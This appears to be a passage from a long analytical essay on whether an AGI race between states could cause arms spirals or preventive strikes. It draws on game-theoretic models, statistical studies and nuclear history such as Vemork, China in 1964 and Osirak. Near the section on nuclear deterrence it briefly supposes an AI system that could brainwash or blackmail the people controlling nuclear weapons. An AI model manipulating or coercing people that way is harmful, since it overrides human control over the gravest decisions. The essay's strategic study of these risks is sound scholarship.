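Jervis thinks Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well, because each side sharply raised its defence budget when the other did. The theory leaves out much that matters for AI. The governments in its equations never look ahead, ask why their rival is arming or try to negotiate. Their fear is a fixed number, although in reality an inspection could lower it or a breakthrough could raise it overnight. No real state can keep building forever, and the equations do not cover how a race ends, whether in war, exhaustion or an agreement. They also leave out any advantage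 from finishing first, which is a large part of the attraction of AGI. The equations treat each side's capabilities as known to the other, but governments have to guess at a rival's AI.

Seitz and Ji (2025) describe how an arms race between two states can spill over to a third. New non-nuclear weapons and better missile defences, built with one enemy in mind, may also threaten another country's nuclear forces, giving that country its own reason to arm.

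### How fear of a few aggressors can spread to everyone

Jervis suggested that spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) examines uncertainty about a rival's motives and shows that perfectly rational leaders can end up in a spiral, even when almost all of them would prefer that nobody arm.

In their model, two states decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of arming, *c*, which can include political and moral costs as well as money, but not its rival's. A state that arms alone gains a small advantage. A state that stays unarmed while its rival arms suffers a loss, *d*. Setting the gain from arming alone at 0.1 gives these payoffs:

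| | Rival arms | Rival does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −*c* | 0.1 − *c* |
| **Do not arm** | −*d* | 0 |

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A state whose cost is below 0.1 will arm whatever its rival does, because the gain is larger than the cost, so 10% of states are aggressors in this sense. The other 90% would stay unarmed if sure that their rival would too.

But they cannot be sure. Suppose *d* is 1 and a state with a cost of 0.15 knows there is a 10% chance that its rival is an aggressor. If it stays unarmed, it loses 0.1 on average. If it arms, it bears the cost of 0.15 but gains 0.1 nine times out of ten, for an average loss of 0.06. So this peaceful state arms, as does every other state with a cost below 0.19.

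The chance of facing an armed rival has now risen from 10% to 19%. That leads states with costs up to 0.271 to arm, which raises the danger again. Each leader can work through this whole chain in their head before anyone has built a weapon.

| Round of reasoning | Share arming if *d* = 0.6 | Share arming if *d* = 0.8 | Share arming if *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 17% | 19% |
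| 3 | 17.5% | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 25.3% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 32.4% | 65.1% |
| Final result | 20% | 33% | 100% |

The final share of states that arm is 0.1/(1.1 − *d*), where *d* is the loss from being unprepared. When *d* is 0.6, fear of the aggressors doubles the share that arm to 0.2, and then it stops spreading. When *d* is 1, every state arms. Baliga and Sjöström's theorem covers the severe case, in which staying unarmed against an armed rival is worse than arming at even the highest cost. The two milder columns show the same reasoning applied to smaller dangers.

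In the severe case, where *d* = 1, having fewer aggressors does not help. If the gain from arming alone falls from 0.1 to 0.01, only 1% of states will arm regardless of what others do, but everyone still ends up arming. When *d* = 0.6, the same change cuts the final share of states that arm from 20% to about 2%. A government that believes losing the race to AGI would be ruinous is like a state with a high *d*, and may race even against a rival it thinks is almost certainly peaceful.

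Fear does not always spread this far. It passes from states that can arm cheaply to those for which arming costs slightly more, so it can die out if too few states in the first group exist to frighten the rest. It also depends on both governments being very unsure about each other, and can't take hold if everyone knows what one of them wants.

Baliga and Sjöström also find that talking can help, even though nothing forces either side to tell the truth. Suppose each state first sends a friendly or a tough message. States that find arming costly sincerely send a friendly message, and the most aggressive states send one too, hoping to catch their rival unarmed. States in between mostly want to do whatever their rival does, so they send a tough message, which lets them predict the rival's choice. If both states send tough messages, neither arms, but if only one does, both arm.

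This arrangement works because the states in between, which had spread fear from the aggressors to everyone else, have identified themselves. When two states both send friendly messages, each knows the other is either peaceful or one of the rare aggressors, so the peaceful ones can risk not arming. If aggressors are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from 100% to almost zero.

Talk can still fail because both sides may ignore the messages. If striking first would bring a large advantage, even a state that trusts its rival may attack. A friendly message can also be deceptive. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, without intending to keep his word. Britain had made a friendly offer in 1913, when Winston Churchill proposed that both countries stop building warships for a year, but Germany took a tough line and the naval race continued.

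### Do arms races lead to war?

Arms races are wasteful even if they end peacefully, and political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether they also make war more likely. Michael Wallace (1979) started the modern debate in *Arms Races and Escalation*, which compared disputes between major powers that followed an arms race with disputes that did not. Paul Diehl (1983), in a paper with the same title, tried to repeat the work and got a very different answer. Susan Sample (1997) tried to resolve the disagreement in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*. The most recent figures come from *simple tests for arms races war*, a blog post by Miller (2025) that reviews the earlier studies and adds a new analysis.

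| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Critics soon found problems with Wallace's result. Miller explains that Wallace never made the arms race measure public and that others could not reproduce it. The formula may also have counted cases as arms races when only one side was arming. Most of the support came from the two world wars. Wallace split them into pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate case, which makes a few decisions to go to war look like a large body of evidence.

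Diehl's recount found no statistically clear link between arms races and war, but it included only 13 arms races, so it could easily have missed a real effect. With one war fewer, the rate of war would have dropped from 23% to 15%, close to the rate for other disputes.

Sample used Diehl's own measure on a larger set of disputes. Of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race, 14 became wars, compared with about six expected if arms races made no difference. A gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in 10,000. Sample found a link between arms races and war with every combination of measures and disputes, and the link remained when the contested pairs from the world wars were removed.

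Miller's analysis covers confrontations between long-standing rivals and counts one as a war if at least 1,000 people died. In this analysis, war was again two to three times as common after both sides had been arming. However, Miller is still revising the measure of military build-ups and warns against using it uncritically.

The later studies therefore support a much weaker link than Wallace reported. Even after an arms race, roughly three-quarters of disputes ended without war. Most wars also broke out without a preceding arms race, including 180 of the 200 in Miller's data.

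These figures are also limited because every case begins with a dispute. They measure how dangerous a dispute is once it has begun, not how dangerous it is to enter an arms race. The data would not show whether a military build-up had frightened a rival out of starting a dispute, or whether an arms race had caused disputes that would not otherwise have happened.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. States usually arm against countries they already expect to fight, so hostility could cause both the arms race and the war. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by urging researchers to find out whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. But the critics have not shown that arming prevents war. In all four studies, war was more common after an arms race than without one.

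Miller favours the political scientist John Vasquez's explanation, in which arms races are one of several steps towards war. The underlying quarrel is often about territory. Arming then deepens the mistrust, closes off peaceful solutions and strengthens the hawks in each country. The United States and China already have a dangerous territorial issue in Taiwan, which also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. The historical record gives that worry some support, although Miller admits that evidence about warships is a limited guide to the present.

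## Why can striking first look better than waiting?

Most disputes end without war, even after an arms race. War is expensive, and either side could lose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how fear alone could give a government a reason to start a war, even if it only wants to be left alone.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both want the burglar to leave. But each may shoot out of fear that the other is about to, and seeing that the other has this fear gives each more reason to shoot first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

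Fear spreads here much as it does in Baliga and Sjöström's model of arming, but there is far less time to correct a mistake. A state that falls behind in an arms race can build more next year, but one that loses its forces in a surprise attack may never get another chance to act. The danger also depends on shooting first being an advantage. If the burglar and the householder both wore armour that could stop the first bullet, each could safely wait to see what the other did.

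A nuclear power protects itself through its ability to retaliate after an attack. Schelling therefore thought that measures against surprise attack should give protecting weapons priority over protecting people. If a country's missiles can survive an attack, its leaders don't need to fire them in a hurry and can treat a radar alarm as a possible mistake. Missiles in the open give both sides a reason to rush, because their owner may lose them by waiting and the enemy can destroy them by striking first.

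AI could revive this fear if it seemed to threaten weapons that are now safe from attack. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI and a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. AI projects could also be vulnerable to a first strike, like missiles in the open. If two states each ran an AI system in their own data centres, and each system could wreck the other state's data centres by hacking, the state that attacked first might destroy the system its rival needed to defend itself and hit back.

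### Fear without greed

Fear is hard to separate from greed in real wars because aggressors usually say they were afraid. *Preemptive Strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes a game designed to separate the two. Two players each received some money and a button. Pressing the button cost the attacker a small sum, took a much larger sum from the other player and disabled that player's button. If neither pressed it before time ran out, both kept all their money.

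Nobody could make money by attacking, which removed greed as a motive. To check for spite, the researchers ran another version in which only one player had a working button. That player was safe from attack and so had no defensive reason to press it.

A fairly small suspicion can make an attack sensible in this game. Suppose that attacking costs 100 yen and that the victim loses 1,000. A player who attacks first loses 100 yen for certain, while a player who waits loses, on average, 1,000 yen multiplied by the chance that the other player attacks. Attacking is cheaper on average if that chance is above 10%. The chance can be that high even if the other player is not hostile, because a nervous player may also attack.

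Players attacked much more often when both had a button than when only one did. The same researchers repeated the game with 176 people in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-Induced Aggression* (2017), and again found that fear led to attacks but spite did not. They divided the players into groups on a trivial basis, but players were no more likely to attack someone from the other group than someone from their own. In separate experiments, reported in *Preemptive Strikes* (2017), the psychologist Nir Halevy varied the risk of being attacked, and players struck more often when the risk was higher. People who first recalled a time they felt hopeful attacked less than those who recalled feeling afraid or happy.

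The players were strangers playing for small sums, and a player who lost the button could not retaliate. Governments can talk to each other, take advice and, if they have nuclear weapons, retaliate. The experiments are good evidence that fear can cause an attack that neither greed nor spite would, but we cannot infer from them how often a government would behave this way.

### Why don't the two sides make a deal?

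*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, begins with the puzzle of why wars happen at all. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so whatever settlement a war would produce, both sides could do better by agreeing to a similar one beforehand.

Suppose two states both want something worth 1. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 0.15 in the fighting whether it wins or not. War is therefore worth 0.35 to each on average, and both would prefer any split that gave them more than that. Many splits would, including half each.

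Fearon gives three reasons why two sensible governments might fight. They may bluff about their strength or determination, so each misjudges what the other would accept. They may be fighting over something they cannot divide. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which they can see a deal that would benefit them both, but at least one would later have reason to break it.

An advantage in striking first can create a commitment problem even between equals. If the attacker wins 60% of the time and fighting brings losses of 0.15, a surprise attack is worth 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 to either side, so both do better with an even split, which gives each 0.5. But if the attacker wins 80% of the time, a surprise attack is worth 0.65. No agreement can give both states that much, so at least one would always gain by breaking it with a surprise attack. The situation resembles that of the burglar and the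 householder, except that the two states can try to make a deal.

Shifts in power cause the commitment problem described earlier, because nothing can hold a rising state to its promises. The state's neighbour may prefer to fight now, while its own chance of winning is still good. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power are the common cause of several seemingly different kinds of war. He also thought they explained long wars better than bluffing does, because each side soon learns from fighting how strong the other is, but fighting does not make a rising state's promises more reliable.

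### A worked example

Suppose two states share something worth one unit every year, such as influence over a region. Each state values next year's unit at 0.9 of this year's, the following year's at 0.81, and so on. All the years together are then worth 10, and the years after this one are worth 9.

The fearful state's share of power is *p*<sub>1</sub> now and will be *p*<sub>2</sub> from next year on. If it goes to war now, it has a chance *p*<sub>1</sub> of winning everything for good, and it loses *c* in the fighting. War is therefore worth 10*p*<sub>1</sub> − *c*.

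If it waits, the most its rival can do to buy peace is to give it the whole unit this year. From next year the rival is stronger and gives it only the share *p*<sub>2</sub>. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 9*p*<sub>2</sub>. Striking is better when:

10*p*<sub>1</sub> − *c* > 1 + 9*p*<sub>2</sub>

Suppose the two sides are equal today, so that *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5. If the fearful state expects its share to fall to 0.1, war is worth 5 − *c* and waiting is worth 1.9, so striking is better if *c* is less than 3.1. If it expects to stay equal, waiting is worth 5.5, so waiting is better even if *c* is 0.

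| Fearful state's share of power later (*p*<sub>2</sub>) | Highest cost at which a strike pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | Never pays |

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the fall from 0.5 to 0.1 is sudden, the fearful state loses 0.4 in every later year, which is worth 3.6 altogether. Its rival can offer it only an extra half unit this year, which leaves the shortfall of 3.1 shown in the table. If the same fall takes ten years, at 0.04 a year, the fearful state loses only 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 by putting off the war for one more year, and the half unit more than makes up for that. The same is true every year after, so striking is never better than waiting. A rival can therefore compensate the fearful state if its AI improves slowly, but might not be able to in an intelligence explosion.

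Nuclear weapons make a strike riskier because retaliation could cause a terrible loss. Suppose that loss would be 50 units, five times the value of everything the two states are competing for, and the attacker's other losses would be 1 unit. If *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.1, a strike that was otherwise certain to work would be worth 2.1 units more than waiting, before counting the risk of retaliation, and a 4.2% chance of retaliation would cancel that advantage.

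The attack might also fail. Suppose the rival then becomes stronger anyway and offers nothing extra this year. The fearful state would get 0.1 a year, worth 1 in total.

| Chance that the strike works | Highest cost at which it pays | Highest chance of retaliation it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1 | 4.2% |
| 75% | 2.1 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| 25% | 0.1 | Never pays |

To justify an attack with an even chance of success, a government would need to be 99.8% sure that its rival would not respond with nuclear weapons. Few intelligence services could be that sure about a missile strike on Chinese or American soil, but they might be more confident about an untraceable computer virus.

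The example overstates the case for attacking by assuming that a victory settles everything for good, whereas a successful attack on an AI project might only delay it. But the example also assumes that the rival concedes everything it can to keep the peace, which real rivals seldom do. If the rival offers nothing extra this year, the highest cost at which a strike that is certain to succeed is worthwhile rises from 3.1 to 3.6.

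### Attacking a programme that may not exist

*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, drops the earlier assumption that the fearful state knows its rival is getting stronger. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in weapons, which its rival may be able to deter. If the rival can see the investment, the threat of war is enough to prevent it, and there is peace. If the state can invest in secret, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without firm evidence that the weapon exists.

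In Debs and Monteiro's model, the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is that the country attacked was not building the weapons its attacker feared. This is because a government that can attack effectively and with fairly small losses may act on weak evidence. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

The worked example can show how little evidence a state might need before it strikes. Let *q* be the chance that the rival has a secret project that will cut the fearful state's share of power from 0.5 to 0.1. If there is no project, the share stays at 0.5. The highest cost at which a strike is worthwhile is 3.6*q* − 0.5. If *q* is below about 14%, the fearful state should not strike even at zero cost. If *q* is 50%, it will strike at any cost below 1.3, although half of the states it attacks under these conditions will have no secret project.

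Such suspicions would be hard to settle in AI. Brundage doubts that outside observation alone could show whether a computing site is doing civilian or military work. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when nobody knows what anyone else has. She concludes that a faster and more open race could be safer, because rivals would know more about each other's progress. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, since it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Debs and Monteiro's argument supports Kreps on openness but not on speed, because a rapid shift in power makes a strike attractive.

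Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a state racing to superintelligence seriously risks great-power war unless its rivals fail to see why superintelligence matters, do not know about the project or believe they can win. They think a project of that size probably could not be kept secret. Even if it could, rivals who knew this would have reason to worry about states that had no project.

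### What would have to be true for an attack over AI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), written for RAND, applies this kind of reasoning to AGI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the four variables in its framework in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025): the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different kinds of attack would work, what an attacker would lose by launching them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

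An attack is more tempting if AGI will shift the balance of power quickly, by a large amount and for a long time. In the worked example, this is a low *p*<sub>2</sub> reached in one jump. Clark notes that the danger falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because states that are behind may think they can still catch up. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller assumed in 2025 that AGI would not arrive before the 2030s and would then take more than a few years to spread through major economies and militaries. That would leave time for compensation, although a state might have to accept much of it on trust.

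Mueller points out that an attacker has many targets to choose from, including chip factories, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. A defender may gain little from protecting most of these if the rest are still vulnerable. But an attacker may also gain little from destroying one site, because a large industry can lose it and carry on. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed and hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that progress does not depend on a few critical sites. These protections make an attack less useful once they are finished, but a frightened rival may see a reason to strike while they are still being built.

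If a state bombed a nuclear-armed rival's data centres, the rival could destroy its cities in return. Hacking them might bring the attacker very little harm, especially if the victim could not prove who did it. Mueller warns that defences which only lower the odds of success will not deter a state that loses almost nothing by trying. In the table above, a strike that works only a quarter of the time is a bad idea if its cost is 1, but worth trying if its cost is 0.05 and it carries no risk of retaliation. The low-cost attack is therefore the one to expect, and it could start a larger conflict that neither side had accounted for.

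A rival's strength is frightening only if the rival might use it. British nuclear submarines could destroy France, but France does not plan to attack them. Leaders have much more reason to act early if they think that a stronger China or a stronger America would make intolerable demands. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States reduce this fear by showing that it would not use AI to trample other countries. Even a modest increase in their confidence might be enough to keep them from choosing war. The commitment problem arises again, because a country that is restrained today may have a different government by the time it is much stronger.

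Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to rely on forecasts. This helps explain the finding about monopolies, which may seem surprising because the state that is behind has more to fear. The state with AGI might also be able to use it in the attack, and it has little to gain from a deal. A leader that expects its share of power to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 loses 0.4 a year, the same as the state that was falling from 0.5 to 0.1, but its rival could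 offer it only another 0.1 this year. A strike that was certain to work would be worthwhile if the leader's losses from it were no more than 3.5, slightly above the limit of 3.1 for the other state.

A state that is behind might also have reasons not to attack. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to copy their work and put it to better use. Sabotaging those companies would then destroy the research that China hoped to exploit. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could effectively control AGI built by a private laboratory.

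### Leaders have to believe it

All four variables describe leaders' expectations, which can be wrong. Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. A president who expects AGI to be another useful technology, like the internet, has no reason to attack another country over it.

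Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers. Telling leaders how powerful AI might become could make them readier to attack, but keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. Keeping quiet seems the weaker option by late 2026, because the American president is already saying that whoever wins AI wins. Advisers can still influence what leaders believe about how fast AI will advance and how long a lead would last. Those beliefs give leaders who already think AI is important a reason to strike.

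For now, disbelief may make a preventive attack less likely. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, having no experience of it. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The danger would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, because the evidence that ended policymakers' disbelief would also suggest that they had little time left to act.

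RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about what AGI will be like might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking large risks when they cannot tell how big or how near the danger is. The calculation with *q* partly supports both claims. A small chance of disaster does not justify a strike that would bring heavy losses, but leaders do not have to be sure of disaster before a strike with small losses looks worthwhile.

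Leaders who think they have little time may decide less carefully. In the exercises that Predd and colleagues ran, players based their advice partly on how long they thought the government had to act. The more aggressive responses would have required officials to bypass the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they give people a chance to object, so a government that bypassed them because it felt rushed would lose one of its checks when it was most likely to make a mistake.

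### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

In the worked example, the chance of retaliation did more than anything else to make a strike unattractive, so it would matter a great deal if AI could remove that chance. Fearon, in his essay for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI is very unlikely to do this.

Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the larger and stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can keep raising its bid even if it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America has vastly more warheads, soldiers and wealth, but it has not been able to force North Korea to give up its weapons programme.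 Fearon sees no reason why a further advantage from AGI would work any better against a nuclear power.

Nuclear weapons affect both sides of the strike condition. They make attacking a rival more dangerous, and they limit what the rival can later do to the state that is behind. If a state's own warheads would keep its share of power from falling below 0.4 whatever happened in AI, it could tolerate losing the race, and a strike would be worthwhile only if the losses from it were less than 0.4.

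To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear forces in one blow or build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon argues that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in a disarming strike, so even a very intelligent system could not reliably estimate the chance of success. Some of the information it would need does not exist. For example, if a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in private, the system could not predict the choice before the order goes out.

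Hacking might disable the enemy's command systems, but probably only temporarily. The attacker would still have to destroy the enemy's weapons or overthrow its government before the systems came back. The enemy could also make its communications harder to break into, for example by using printed tables of random codes.

A shield against missiles would not be enough either. Nuclear powers could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's country in advance, or leave them on the seabed. Russia has reacted to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own. Fearon reports a suggestion that, if AI made it possible to find submarines in the ocean, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

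AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that this view underestimates superintelligence, and that a state with sole access to it might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. The argument depends less on any particular weapon than on the ability to keep inventing new ones faster than anyone else. Countermeasures take time to build, and a rival might need a new one before it had finished the last. The article also says assurances are unlikely to help, since Russia would not be comforted by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

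Like other sceptics, Fearon answers that factories and armies would be slow to use new ideas. He also objects to imagining an AI that can do anything the laws of physics allow. If such an AI were coming, he writes, racing for it would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with it, and the only rational course would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere at once. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, without being improbable. They also suggest that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

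Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different systems. Fearon's argument is strong for AI that is somewhat better than people, and for the first years after a breakthrough, when factories and armies would still limit what it could do. It is weaker for a vastly more capable system that has had time to build. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own, and no answer to a system that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons. A government deciding whether to attack would usually face the early case, because by the later one an attack would probably come too late. Fearon's nuclear argument is therefore most reliable when a decision to strike is most likely.

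Even in the early case, though, nuclear weapons protect a country's survival much better than they protect its interests elsewhere. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that its opponent cares less about, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear weapons also do little to deter minor sabotage, since a threat to launch missiles over a corrupted training run is hard to believe. Some American strategists want states to take advantage of this by openly threatening to sabotage one another's bids for AI dominance.

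Fearon thinks leaders are unlikely to launch a planned first strike just because AI has improved their odds. He worries more about Schelling's problem, in which each side in a severe crisis begins to fear that the other is about to attack. Like Schelling, he would make the weapons harder to destroy so that neither side has to rush to use them. Some ways of protecting them are themselves dangerous. To stop an enemy from hijacking missiles in flight, for example, a state could program them in advance and cut off all contact after launch. Fearon mentions this only as an emergency measure and compares it to *Dr. Strangelove*.

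## What happened when states attacked or stole technology they feared?

Theory can show when a frightened government has reason to attack, but not how often governments attack or whether attacking works. The closest historical precedent is nuclear weapons. Since 1939, states have raced to build the bomb, wrecked plants that might produce it, rounded up scientists and stolen designs, often knowing little about how far the other side had got.

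### The German bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin. Physicists who had fled Hitler soon realised that this might make a bomb possible. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt of the danger. It pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The American effort started small and became the Manhattan Project in 1942, which cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. Many of its scientists joined because they thought Germany had a head start.

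The Allies also tried to slow Germany's nuclear program. German physicists wanted heavy water for their reactor, and their only large source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts the first raid on Vemork as the first attempted strike on a nuclear plant.

| Date | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1942 | British commandos set out in gliders | The gliders crashed far from the plant |
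| February 1943 | Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy-water equipment | Production stopped for a few months |
| November 1943 | American aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs | Another delay of a few months, after which Germany decided to move the heavy water |
| February 1944 | Saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it | Germany lost most of the shipment, and 18 people died |

The Allies needed four attempts over 15 months, even though few targets could be better suited to sabotage than a single plant that the enemy could not easily replace.

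The German project was much weaker than they feared. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. The Germans never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, which the Americans managed in December 1942. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was not doing large-scale work on a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was unwilling to rely on that conclusion.

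The Alsos mission was an American team that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German nuclear research. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers showing that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The following spring the mission seized about 1,100 tons of uranium ore, took apart an experimental reactor and detained leading physicists, including Werner Heisenberg.

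By then the Americans were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Researchers at Georgia Tech describe Allied and Soviet forces racing to capture German scientists, to weaken Hitler's programme and to use their knowledge at home. In March 1945 Groves had more than 600 bombers attack a uranium works at Oranienburg, near Berlin, mainly to keep it from the Soviet Union, an American ally whose army was about to reach it.

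The discovery that Germany had no bomb did not stop the Manhattan Project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left when he learned of it, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test and three months before the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The war with Japan gave the government a new use for the weapon, so we cannot tell whether the project would have survived in peacetime. But the project had acquired money, factories and purposes that did not depend on fear of a German bomb. A government that started an AI programme to beat China could likewise continue it after intelligence showed that China was not racing.

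### The attack on China that Washington rejected

In the early 1960s American officials expected China to test a nuclear bomb soon. President Kennedy worried that China's form of government and ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*). The options officials debated included sending Taiwanese saboteurs to wreck key plants and attacking the plants with small nuclear weapons, according to declassified documents examined in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000).

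Kennedy first looked for Soviet help. In July 1963 he asked Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow negotiating a ban on most nuclear tests, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help restrain China or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, although his relations with Beijing were bad.

Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, was questioning whether a Chinese bomb would matter as much as Kennedy feared. Johnson thought China would have a few weapons that it could not use without risking its own destruction, so the balance of power in Asia would change little. He also thought an attack would probably only buy time and would make the United States look like the aggressor. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack alone.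 They left open the option of striking if a war with China began for some other reason. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

An attack on China's nuclear programme might well have failed, because American analysts had misjudged which part of it was closest to success. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium.

The worst fears about a nuclear China did not come true, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test. Robert Johnson's view also fits later research on nuclear blackmail. Fuhrmann cites an analysis of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 that found nuclear states were no more likely than others to get what they demanded. The peace was not secure, however, and during a border crisis in 1969 the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites itself.

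American officials could wait because their own arsenal would still protect them after China had the bomb. They rejected the first of the five premises that make an attack look necessary, which is that the new technology would give its holder a decisive advantage. A government facing a rival's superintelligence would have less reason to reject that premise, though it could still rely on its nuclear weapons for a time.

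### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the raid, Saddam Hussein would have built several nuclear bombs and another Holocaust would have followed. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, which made the danger easy to believe.

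For years many people treated the raid as the model of a successful preventive attack. It destroyed the reactor, caused few deaths and did not start a larger war, and Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991.

Iraqi sources later cast doubt on that success. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme. Iraq's earlier interest in a bomb had lacked direction and organisation, but after the raid Saddam put far more resources into the work. By 1991, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

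The political scientist Dan Reiter also doubts that the reactor was as dangerous as Israel believed. It was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and foreign technicians or inspectors would probably have noticed if Iraq had tried. According to Reiter's figures, repeated in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012), the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

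These figures do not show how much of the growth the raid caused. Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran, which would have given Saddam a reason to want a bomb even without the raid. But the secrecy is easier to connect to the attack, because Israel had just shown that a visible reactor was easy to bomb.

Defenders of the raid can reasonably reply that without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which Braut-Hegghammer agrees was harder and slower. Fuhrmann and Kreps add that France, Iraq's most important supplier, refused to help the nuclear programme after the attack. A larger programme that relied on enrichment may have taken longer to produce a bomb than a smaller one with a French reactor. Begin also could not have known that foreign technicians would catch any cheating, or that France would act if they did.

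Both sides could be partly right. Suppose a bomb takes ten units of work, and a state has finished four and does one more each year, so it needs another six years. An attack then destroys three of the finished units.

| What happens | Work left | Work done each year | Years until the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Attack, with no change in effort | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Attack, after which the state doubles its effort | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
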